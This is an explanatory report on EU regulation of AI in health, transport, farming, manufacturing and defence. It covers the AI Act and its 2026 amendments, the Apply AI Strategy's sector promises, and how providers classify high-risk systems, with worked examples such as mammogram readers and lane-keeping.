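# AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defence under EU law: sector priorities and safety obligations

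## How EU law regulates AI in products, and when the rules apply

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. It covers almost the whole economy, from hiring tools to surgical robots, but excludes purely military systems. For physical products such as medical devices and cars, it works alongside older EU safety laws for each kind of product. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed the high-risk rules and removed factory machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also promotes AI in many of the same industries through its Apply AI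 Strategy of October 2025, which creates no legal duties.

What a company must do about AI safety depends heavily on which product law covers its system, so the older laws come first.

### How the EU makes products safe

EU product law began largely as trade policy. When member states each had their own technical rules for lifts, toys and boilers, a manufacturer could need a new approval in each one. The EU responded with laws that set only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve, an approach now called the New Legislative Framework. For example, machinery law requires that a machine not start unexpectedly, but leaves the design of the switch to the manufacturer.

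European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that supply the technical detail. A standard counts as harmonised once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't use them has to work out for itself what the law requires and convince others that its product complies.

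Before selling a product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets its requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for many low-risk products, but for riskier ones it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, which may examine the design, test samples or audit the company's quality management. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale and can demand documents, test products and order dangerous ones off the market.

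Cars and aircraft follow a different model, in which a public authority must approve the product before it is sold. For cars this is called type-approval. The authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the rules, and the manufacturer may then build and sell vehicles of that type. The AI Act follows the CE-mark model, so it was fairly easy to combine with other laws that use that model and much harder to combine with laws that don't.

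### The AI Act's levels of risk

The Act prohibits the practices at the top of its scale outright. These include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, which adds that many of the bans have exceptions. The exception for emotion recognition covers medical and safety uses, so the ban does not apply to a system that monitors a lorry driver for fatigue. The Omnibus added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

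High-risk systems may go on sale only after the provider has met the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament and Council say these requirements complement product law by addressing dangers specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

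Article 50 adds transparency duties, which can apply to both high-risk and otherwise unregulated systems. The main examples in Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* are that people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes must be identifiable. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the synthetic content they generate. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that this extension never covered the other transparency duties.

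Everything else, such as a program that schedules deliveries for a warehouse, counts as minimal risk under the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, labels this level "not regulated", though one general duty still applies. Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus softened that duty, so organisations do not have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capability.

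The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the legal definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, but one that builds its own and puts it to use under its own name becomes a provider, with far heavier duties. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

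An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is roughly a part that guards against harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. A robot vacuum cleaner and a ventilator may both contain AI, but normally only the ventilator will meet this test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act relies on each sector's existing assessment of how risky a product is. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, biometric identification and the triage of emergency patients.

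### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections, and the legal consequences of being high-risk differ greatly between them. Section A lists laws built on the New Legislative Framework, and Section B lists other product laws, including those on vehicles and aircraft.

Software that reads chest X-rays and marks possible tumours, for example, is a medical device in its own right. EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software of this kind, so Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes it high-risk. The medical device regulation is point 11 in Section A of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, so the Act's requirements apply to the software directly, on top of the medical rules. Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the medical device assessment, along with a check of the provider's quality management system, so the provider does not go through two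 separate procedures. The hospital that uses the software also has duties as a deployer, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

A car's emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians is also high-risk, because it is a safety component and an authority must approve the vehicle type before sale. But vehicle law is in Section B, and under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the final provisions in Articles 102 to 112 apply to such systems. The carmaker therefore does not need an AI Act risk management system for the braking system, the approval authority does not check for one, and a taxi firm that runs the car has no deployer duties under the Act for that system.

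Vehicle law has its own detailed rules on braking, but the Commission still has to add requirements specific to AI. Articles 102 to 109 amend Section B laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. This obligation has bound the Commission since 27 July 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. "Take into account" leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements, and for cars there is no deadline. Under the Omnibus, the sector laws are expected to absorb matching requirements "in due course".

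The arrangement for machinery is firmer. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, a contested step, but it also required the Commission to add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules that a law empowers the Commission to adopt. Those acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements and offer a consistent level of protection. They must also apply by 2 August 2028, while carmakers have no comparable date to plan around.

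Section A has also become more flexible. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts identifying cases where a Section A law already gives protection equivalent to a particular AI Act requirement. In those cases, it may limit the AI Act requirement. Somewhat fewer duties could then apply to the X-ray software, but the overall level of protection must not fall.

### The timetable

The Act applies in stages, shown in the table, which is based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended legal text. The sandboxes in the table are supervised programmes in which a provider can develop and test a system with an authority before putting it on the market.

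| Date | What applies or falls due | Date before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, original prohibitions | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate authorities | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; older systems must mark synthetic content | None |
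| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply | Same |

The requirements apply to the X-ray software from 2 August 2028. They do not apply directly to Section B products such as the car, so that date by itself changes very little for the car.

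The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and the late establishment of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, which together made compliance costlier than they had expected. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, with the others still in development. Without the standards, a provider loses the presumption of conformity, and a notified body has no agreed criteria to assess against.

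The extra time may not be enough. Under the amended Act, the new dates apply even if the standards are still missing. The supporting guidance will also arrive late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how companies can combine AI Act duties with those under Section A laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale, three months before the Annex III rules begin. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave Brussels more time. That is a fair description for medical devices so far, because the requirements that will apply in 2028 are largely those of 2024. But it understates the change for machinery, which moved to a different legal regime.

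### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) of the Act exempts AI systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that point. The article refers only to "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 113 gives two such dates for the chapter's requirements. The natural reading is that each system follows the date for its own category, which is 2 December 2027 for a recruitment tool and 2 August 2028 for the X-ray software.

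The exemption also covers some units sold after the cut-off date. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date may go on selling further units with no additional obligations, provided the design stays the same. This differs from the usual approach in product law. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first making available of a system in the EU, and product law ordinarily applies that idea to each individual unit, so a unit sold after the cut-off would have to meet the new rules even if identical ones went on sale earlier. Under the recital, a private clinic could buy the X-ray software new in 2031, from a model first sold in July 2028, and receive a product that nobody has assessed against the AI Act, although the medical device rules would still apply in full.

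Whether an older system keeps its exemption therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's recital 177 equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That definition is hard to apply to older systems because they never had an initial assessment under the Act. A provider that retrains its model every few months cannot safely assume that the exemption will last.

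High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin get no permanent exemption if they are "intended to be used by public authorities". Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that the Omnibus did not change this date. Systems first marketed after the rules begin must comply from the start, including those bought by public bodies. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and border control.

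The 2030 date matters most to public hospitals, but it is uncertain whether it covers them. The Act does not define "public authority". Its Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, uses the phrase "bodies governed by public law", which suggests that the drafters had other words for when they wanted to include every publicly run institution. Yet in some countries a region or municipality runs its hospitals directly, which makes the hospital hard to separate from the authority. The phrase "intended to be used by" also makes the provider's plans for the product relevant, so a company that sells the same version of its software to public and private hospitals may have to make that version comply for all of them. A public hospital with older diagnostic software would benefit from getting a written commitment from the supplier long before 2030, because it cannot produce the supplier's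 technical documentation itself.

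## What the Apply AI Strategy promises five sectors

The EU's sector priorities come from policy papers, chiefly the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of 8 October 2025, which covers ten industrial sectors and the public sector. The AI Act does not list priority sectors. Recital 4, part of the law's explanatory opening, only gives examples of fields where AI can bring benefits. These include healthcare, agriculture, transport, energy, education and sport, but not manufacturing or defence.

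### How the Commission chose its sectors

The list of priority sectors has changed over time. In its 2021 Coordinated Plan on AI, the Commission picked out health, mobility, agriculture, robotics, the environment, the public sector, and policing and migration, but not defence. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) set the broader aim of making the EU a leading "AI continent", and the Apply AI Strategy followed six months later.

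The European Commission calls its chosen industries strategic but gives no criteria or ranking to explain the choice. It does describe its consultations, which included a public consultation, a call for evidence and 17 meetings with people from the sectors. Attendance at the meetings, listed in an annex, was very uneven. The two on transport were open to all and drew about 900 participants in total, while the four on manufacturing, robotics and defence admitted only experts and drew about 85. Each meeting already concerned a particular sector, so participants probably influenced the measures more than the choice of sectors.

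The newest list is shorter, with six priorities: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented it in a blueprint on 30 November 2026. He also proposed ten initiatives and called for simpler rules and the certification of AI models, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The Commission has said only that it will review the recommendations. Snabe is also chairman of Siemens, according to Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*. Siemens sells factory automation, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules for industrial AI.

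### The promises, sector by sector

The most detailed promises are for health. The Commission said it would establish "AI-powered advanced screening centres" to detect cancer and cardiovascular disease earlier and to bring services to areas that lack hospitals or specialists. The centres are supposed to test AI tools in everyday clinical work, because software that performs well in one hospital may do worse with another's scanners and patients. A separate network of experts will write guidance for hospitals on checking a tool locally and monitoring it once it is in use. The guidance is due by the end of 2027, about seven months before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical software. The Commission also promised a drug discovery competition and proposals to bring medical devices to market faster "without compromising safety".

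In transport, the main promise is Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities), an initiative meant to bring self-driving vehicles into regular service in cities. It aims for Level 4 automation, where the vehicle needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. The Commission also offered developers of driving software access to its AI factories, which are publicly funded supercomputing centres. It acknowledged that the mix of national and EU rules complicates the testing and approval of automated vehicles, but the strategy's transport measures do not change those rules.

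The Commission says farmers hesitate to use AI because of poor data, incompatible formats, platforms tied to a single vendor, lack of time and skills, uncertainty over liability, and fear of losing control over decisions. It offers one flagship measure in response, a shared platform where farmers can find and combine AI tools. The platform could reduce incompatibility between products, but it does not settle who is liable when an AI tool's advice ruins a crop.

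For manufacturing, the Commission plans to support AI models and agents designed for factories. Companies would pool training data through trusted third parties, which would protect their trade secrets. "Acceleration pipelines" would fund projects as they move from the laboratory to the factory. Robotics is a separate sector in the strategy, with its own pipelines and a "catalyst" to bring robot developers together with the industries that use robots. In a smaller measure directly related to safety, the Commission intends to strengthen a manufacturing test facility so that it can help makers of AI-powered machines through certification.

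In defence, the Commission wants to speed up AI for situational awareness and for command and control, meaning systems that collect information from the battlefield and help commanders direct their forces. It also promises highly secure computing centres for training military and space AI models. Part of this programme is dual-use and extends to border security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the same technology may fall under the Act when a border agency uses it.

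### About €1 billion, mostly for pilots and shared facilities

The Commission says it is mobilising around €1 billion for the strategy from its funding programmes, notably Horizon Europe for research, the Digital Europe Programme for deployment, EU4Health and Creative Europe. The strategy gives no breakdown by sector. An equal split among the ten industries and the public sector would give each about €90 million. The whole sum would be only about €450 for each of the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing firms, so it cannot pay for large-scale adoption. Defence can also draw on the European Defence Fund and on SAFE, an EU scheme that lends to member states for defence investment.

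The individual calls for proposals are correspondingly small. For medical imaging, the European Commission offered €9 million for two pilot projects lasting about three years. The grants cover half the costs, and the participating hospitals and companies must fund the rest. For transport, a paper published by the Council of the EU mentions €20 million in 2026 from the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure fund, for digital infrastructure for autonomous driving.

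### What "AI first" asks of organisations

The European Commission encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first" policy. According to its web page on the *Apply AI Strategy*, organisations should consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, while carefully considering its benefits and risks. They do not have to choose AI. A hospital with long waits for scan results would consider diagnostic software, but it could still decide to hire another radiologist instead.

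The Commission leaves each organisation to weigh the benefits and risks. It sets no method or threshold and does not ask organisations to record their reasoning, so the fact that a hospital followed the policy is little evidence that it introduced a system properly. The hospital's legal duties as a deployer apply whether or not it followed the policy.

The Commission combines "AI first" with a "buy European" approach, particularly for the public sector, and favours open-source products. The preference for European products serves industrial policy and can conflict with safety. If the diagnostic tool with the best clinical evidence comes from outside Europe, a public hospital following the Commission's advice has to choose between stronger evidence and a European product, and the Commission does not say which should take priority.

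### The reservations of the Economic and Social Committee

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. On 21 January 2026 it backed the strategy by 212 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Its opinion, *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), nevertheless contains reservations about all five sectors.

The committee's strongest criticisms concern defence. It found that the Commission had concentrated on technology and could have said more about ethics and law, especially how AI-enabled weapons and surveillance systems would comply with international humanitarian law and fundamental rights. This omission is serious because the AI Act does not cover purely military systems.

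On health, the committee supported faster market entry for medical devices only if safety did not suffer, and wanted more effort to inform the public and protect personal data. On transport, it asked for harmonised standards and certification for AI-powered vehicles and warned that regions with weaker digital infrastructure could fall further behind. It thought the strategy needed more activities to help farmers adopt AI. In robotics and manufacturing, it worried mainly about jobs, including how workers would retrain or move to other work.

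The Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The committee called for a revised EU liability framework to close the gaps, but it also warned against "fragmented new obligations" and asked for lighter burdens on small companies. These requests are hard to satisfy together, and they probably reflect the committee's mix of employers and trade unions.

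### Delivery by December 2026

Progress is easiest to see in health. In February, the European Commission opened the first call for members of its network of AI-powered screening centres (*Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*, 2026), and almost 270 healthcare organisations from the EU and neighbouring countries joined. They met online on 11 May (*First meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*, 2026), well before the Commission's mid-2027 deadline for establishing the network. A second call ran until 10 September, and according to EIBIR, a European institute for biomedical imaging research, the network should cover every member state by the end of 2029.

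The 270 screening centres are existing organisations that the Commission invited to join a network, not new facilities it built. They already used, tested or evaluated AI, or were about to introduce it. Such hospitals are likely to be well equipped, but the strategy also promised to reach underserved areas. The two imaging pilots are supposed to help reach those areas, but applications for them closed only on 1 October 2026.

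ADACities also started on time. The European Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026) announced the launch in June and set participating cities the goal of running fleets of 100 or more autonomous vehicles by 2030. Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026) says the call covered robotaxis, public transport shuttles and cars that drive themselves from point to point. By 4 December the Commission had received 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships but had not named any selected cities. Applicants report that national approval procedures differ and that services are hard to finance after the test phase, according to the European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*. A Horizon Europe call for the next stage is open until 16 February 2027, and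 cities that did not take part in the first round can also apply.

A related project under the EU's separate plan for the car industry will create cross-border test areas for autonomous vehicles. Eighteen member states signed a declaration of intent supporting it in June, and 22 countries, including Norway, had signed by late September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). The declaration does not oblige any of them to approve a vehicle.

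The farming platform is due in early 2027. The Commission set a target of the end of 2026 for the manufacturing models and pipelines, the command-and-control measures and the secure computing centres.

It is harder to tell whether the strategy has increased the use of AI. The Commission planned to set up an AI Observatory by mid-2026 to publish indicators for each sector, but its web page describes the Observatory's tracking work only in the future tense. The strategy's starting point is that 13.5% of EU businesses use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share at 20% in 2025, but it collected the data too early for the strategy to have had much effect.

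Eurostat's business survey also leaves out farms, hospitals and armed forces, so it covers only manufacturing and transport companies among the five sectors. It counts a company as an AI user if it uses any one of several AI technologies, so a factory using AI to draft marketing texts counts the same as one using it to control a robot. For farming, the Commission relies on a 2024 McKinsey survey, in which 27% of European growers used yield-monitoring algorithms and 49% used precision-sprayer controllers, about half the American rates. Some of those controllers may not use AI.

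### The promises beside the law

The legal rules for these uses vary much more across sectors than the promises do. The table shows the main legal regime for each use. In several sectors, a simpler product made under the same programme would face lighter rules.

| Sector | Main promise | Law governing the promised use |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Network of screening centres that use AI for early diagnosis | Medical device law, plus the AI Act's high-risk rules directly from 2 August 2028 for software that needs a notified body |
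| Transport | Level 4 vehicles in regular city service | Vehicle type-approval and national traffic law; AI requirements only once the Commission adds them to vehicle law, with no deadline |
| Agri-food | Platform for AI farming tools | Few AI-specific duties for most advisory tools; machinery or tractor law for AI in field machines |
| Manufacturing and robotics | AI models for factories and funding to bring AI and robots into production | Machinery Regulation for safety functions, with AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028; few AI-specific duties for uses such as maintenance forecasts |
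| Defence | AI for situational awareness and command and control | No AI Act duties for exclusively military systems; national law and international humanitarian law apply |

The strategy does not change any of these rules, because it is a communication, a policy paper in which the Commission announces its plans. The promised proposals on medical devices could change the law, but only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

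The strategy's practical value to a provider is help with compliance. The Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk that answers questions and offers an online tool for checking which duties apply. It also committed to guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on how the AI Act fits with sector laws. Developers can test products in realistic conditions at testing and experimentation facilities, or use the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. The results can form part of a product's safety evidence, but the provider still has to complete the conformity assessment or obtain the approval its sector requires.

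Some of this help was less advanced than the Commission suggested. In its plans for ADACities, it called the AI Act's sandboxes and rules on real-world testing "ready to use", but acknowledged in the same document that many member states had not yet set up the authorities the Act requires. The Omnibus later postponed the deadline for sandboxes by a year.

Organisations that accept funding take on additional commitments, which come from the grant and not from the AI Act. In the imaging pilots, qualified medical professionals must review the findings that the AI flags, according to the European Commission's *Large-Scale Pilots of AI and GenAI for Medical Imaging*, and participating medical centres must join the screening network. Each project must also deliver a plan for obtaining regulatory approval, according to a copy of the call text published by EU Funding Assistance. A hospital can therefore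 take part in an EU-funded pilot with software that does not yet have the approval needed for routine use.

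## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and which law governs it

The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and market surveillance authorities can check the classification afterwards. Only AI systems need classifying. These are systems that infer from their input how to produce output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an irrigation timer that follows a fixed schedule does not count. The provider of an AI system can work through six questions in order.

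1. Does the Act exclude the use, as it does for exclusively military systems? If so, the provider can stop here.
2. Is the system a product covered by an Annex I law, or a safety component of one? If not, go to question 5.
3. Does that product need third-party conformity assessment? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1). If not, go to question 5.
4. Is the product law in Section A or Section B? The AI Act's requirements apply directly in Section A. In Section B they reach the product only through the sector's own law.
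5. Does Annex III list the intended use? If so, the system is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless the answer to question 6 is yes. A system that is already high-risk under Article 6(1) can also appear in Annex III.
6. Does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? If so, the system is not high-risk, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

The exemption applies only to Annex III uses. A provider of diagnostic software that is high-risk under Article 6(1) therefore cannot claim it by arguing that the software only prepares images for a doctor.

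### What makes a part a safety component

Software is a product in its own right if the provider sells it independently for its own purpose and an Annex I law regulates it directly. Most other AI in machines, vehicles and appliances can be high-risk under Article 6(1) only as a safety component. The form of delivery makes no difference, so a person detector can qualify as a safety component whether it is built in at the factory or added to existing machines through a software update.

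The Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component of a product or of an AI system still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its "failure or malfunctioning" may endanger people's health and safety or property. The European Parliament and Council added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

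In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, late responses, loss of service and accuracy that declines over time. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss or inconvenience does not count. A smart thermostat that learns a household's routine is not normally a safety component, because a fault would only make the house uncomfortable or raise the bill.

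Several product laws define "safety component" in their own way, but only the AI Act's definition counts when deciding whether a system is high-risk. This remains true for machinery after its move to Section B, so the AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk.

### Optimisation software whose failure is dangerous

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also new, provides that a system is a safety component "notwithstanding" this exclusion if its failure would endanger health and safety.

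The European Commission treats software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though the software's purpose is to save energy. Software that only chooses when to heat the house is not a safety component. Both programs optimise the same appliance, so the provider has to analyse what happens when each one fails to decide whether it is a safety component.

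Article 6(1a) seems to change little where the danger is to people. A system that has no safety function and whose failure would endanger nobody already fell outside the 2024 definition. The new paragraph mainly makes that conclusion easier for a provider to defend, which helps if the assessor is cautious.

The rules are less clear about danger to property. Article 3(14) covers it, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Software that optimises an unattended furnace, where a fault could destroy the furnace without hurting anyone, appears to meet the general definition. Yet Article 6(1a) may exclude it as performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly bring it back in. Two arguments against exclusion are plausible. Software that can wreck a furnace is arguably not used solely for non-safety purposes, and "health and safety" may be shorthand for the longer phrase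 in the definition. Recital 7 of the Omnibus supports the wider reading, because it refers to harm to persons or property. A provider that relies on the narrower reading should keep a written record of its reasons.

### What the provider's description can and cannot decide

According to Recital 7, the provider determines whether a system has a safety function. For example, a company may sell camera software that counts how often workers enter a robot cell, purely for productivity statistics. The software does not gain a safety function just because someone could connect it to the robot's brakes.

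The provider has much less control over the failure test than over the safety-function test. The European Commission lists instructions, technical documentation and promotional material as the key evidence of a safety function, and system architecture and failure modes as the key evidence of danger. Combustion software whose failure would be dangerous can therefore meet the failure test even if the provider calls it an "efficiency assistant".

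A design change can affect whether a system is high-risk. If an independent sensor shuts off the gas before carbon monoxide builds up, a fault in the AI may no longer endanger anyone. The European Commission reasons similarly about software that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines. It does not regard this software as controlling safety, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A provider making this argument needs engineering evidence, including evidence that one fault cannot disable both the AI and the safeguard.

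The Commission's draft is not entirely consistent about maintenance software. It lists detecting wear in safety-related parts as a possible safety function for products, but it treats predictive maintenance of infrastructure as one precaution among several and leaves it outside the high-risk class. A factory supplier whose software predicts when a machine's brakes will wear out should follow the product guidance, which is stricter and closer to its case.

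According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote those uses. When a general-purpose assistant is marketed for almost any task, its intended purpose also includes high-risk uses unless the provider limits the permitted uses consistently across all its materials.

Customers can change a system's classification too. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot that is not high-risk to rank emergency patients, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original supplier must then hand over the necessary documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing. The amended article exempts the supplier from these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital could then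 have little of the information it needs to meet its duties as provider.

### When the product needs outside assessment

Whether a product needs third-party assessment depends on its sector's law, and some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In the European Commission's view, AI in such a product is high-risk even if the manufacturer chooses self-assessment, because the legislator considered the product risky enough to require either outside assessment or the use of standards. The Omnibus clarifies that high-risk status does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body, so some high-risk systems will reach the market without one examining them.

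Under new Article 6(1c), the condition is also not met if a product needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This should help makers of wireless farm sensors and similar connected equipment, whose products might otherwise have faced high-risk rules because of their radio transmitters.

### Annex III uses in the five sectors

Annex III covers eight areas, but farming, manufacturing and defence are not among them. It can still affect companies in those sectors, mainly as employers. The list includes recruitment and several forms of worker management, so a vegetable grower that uses AI to select seasonal workers has a high-risk system even if none of its field equipment is high-risk.

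In transport, Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic. In health, it covers emergency calls, ambulance dispatch, emergency patient triage and decisions on eligibility for essential public healthcare. Biometric identification and emotion recognition can arise in any sector.

Only the listed uses within each area are high-risk, and small differences can decide whether a system is covered. The European Commission treats software that invites people to preventive screening as high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the listed uses, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude patients.

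Human involvement does not take a system out of Annex III because, as the European Commission points out, human oversight is itself one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers also cannot avoid these requirements by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules. If several modules or AI agents together materially influence a decision about a person, the provider has to classify them as one system.

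### The Article 6(3) exemption and registration

An Annex III system is exempt if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the case, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission says providers must interpret these conditions narrowly, because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions.

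Sorting school applications by the year group applied for is a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label affects what the decision-maker reads. Emergency software that shows responders where casualties are and their body temperatures can be exempt if it only organises facts, but ranking those casualties for treatment would go beyond preparation.

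A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. Detecting patterns would normally qualify for the exemption, but this tool remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

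Before placing an exempt system on the market, the provider must document the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the exemption condition that applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration duty but reduced the information required. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment and reclassify the system, and it can impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

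Whether a system is exempt from Annex III or outside it therefore has practical consequences, and similar software can end up in either group. Software that schedules medical appointments is outside point 5(d), the emergency services entry, so it does not need to be registered under that entry. The European Commission's *Employment* examples place software that schedules job interviews within the recruitment entry but treat it as exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider must register it. The database will let buyers and authorities find systems whose providers relied on the exemption, but not those that providers wrongly placed outside Annex III, so it can give only a partial picture of how often systems are misclassified.

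### Ten systems classified

The table applies the procedure to ten systems. It assumes that each one does only what its name suggests.

| System | Result | Deciding reason | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | High-risk, Article 6(1) | It is a medical device that normally needs a notified body | AI Act directly, with medical device law (Section A) |
| Hospital appointment scheduler | Not high-risk | It books appointments without judging urgency or entitlement to care | General AI Act duties |
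| Emergency triage | High-risk, Article 6(2), and possibly Article 6(1) | Annex III lists emergency patient triage | AI Act directly, with medical device law if it is a device |
| Lane-keeping in a car | High-risk, Article 6(1) | A steering error could cause a crash, and the vehicle needs type-approval | Vehicle law (Section B) |
| Traffic-light control | High-risk, Article 6(2) | It directly affects safety in road traffic management | AI Act directly |
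| Robot's person detector | High-risk, Article 6(1), if machinery law requires third-party assessment | Its purpose is to prevent injury | Machinery Regulation (Section B) |
| Weld-quality predictor | Usually not high-risk | It controls quality and is rarely a safety component of a product needing outside assessment | General AI Act duties |
| Shift allocation based on behaviour | High-risk, Article 6(2) | Annex III covers allocating work by individual behaviour | AI Act directly, with employment and data protection law |
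| Crop-disease app | Not high-risk | It is not part of an Annex I product, and Annex III does not list its use | General AI Act duties |
| Military targeting | Outside the Act | Its purpose is exclusively military | National law and international humanitarian law |

The appointment scheduler keeps its classification only while it remains a logistical tool. The European Commission treats software that prioritises eligible people for limited home-care hours as high-risk, because it materially influences their access to care. A hospital scheduler that decides which patients should wait longest would raise the same concern. If it based that decision on a clinical assessment, it might also be a medical device.

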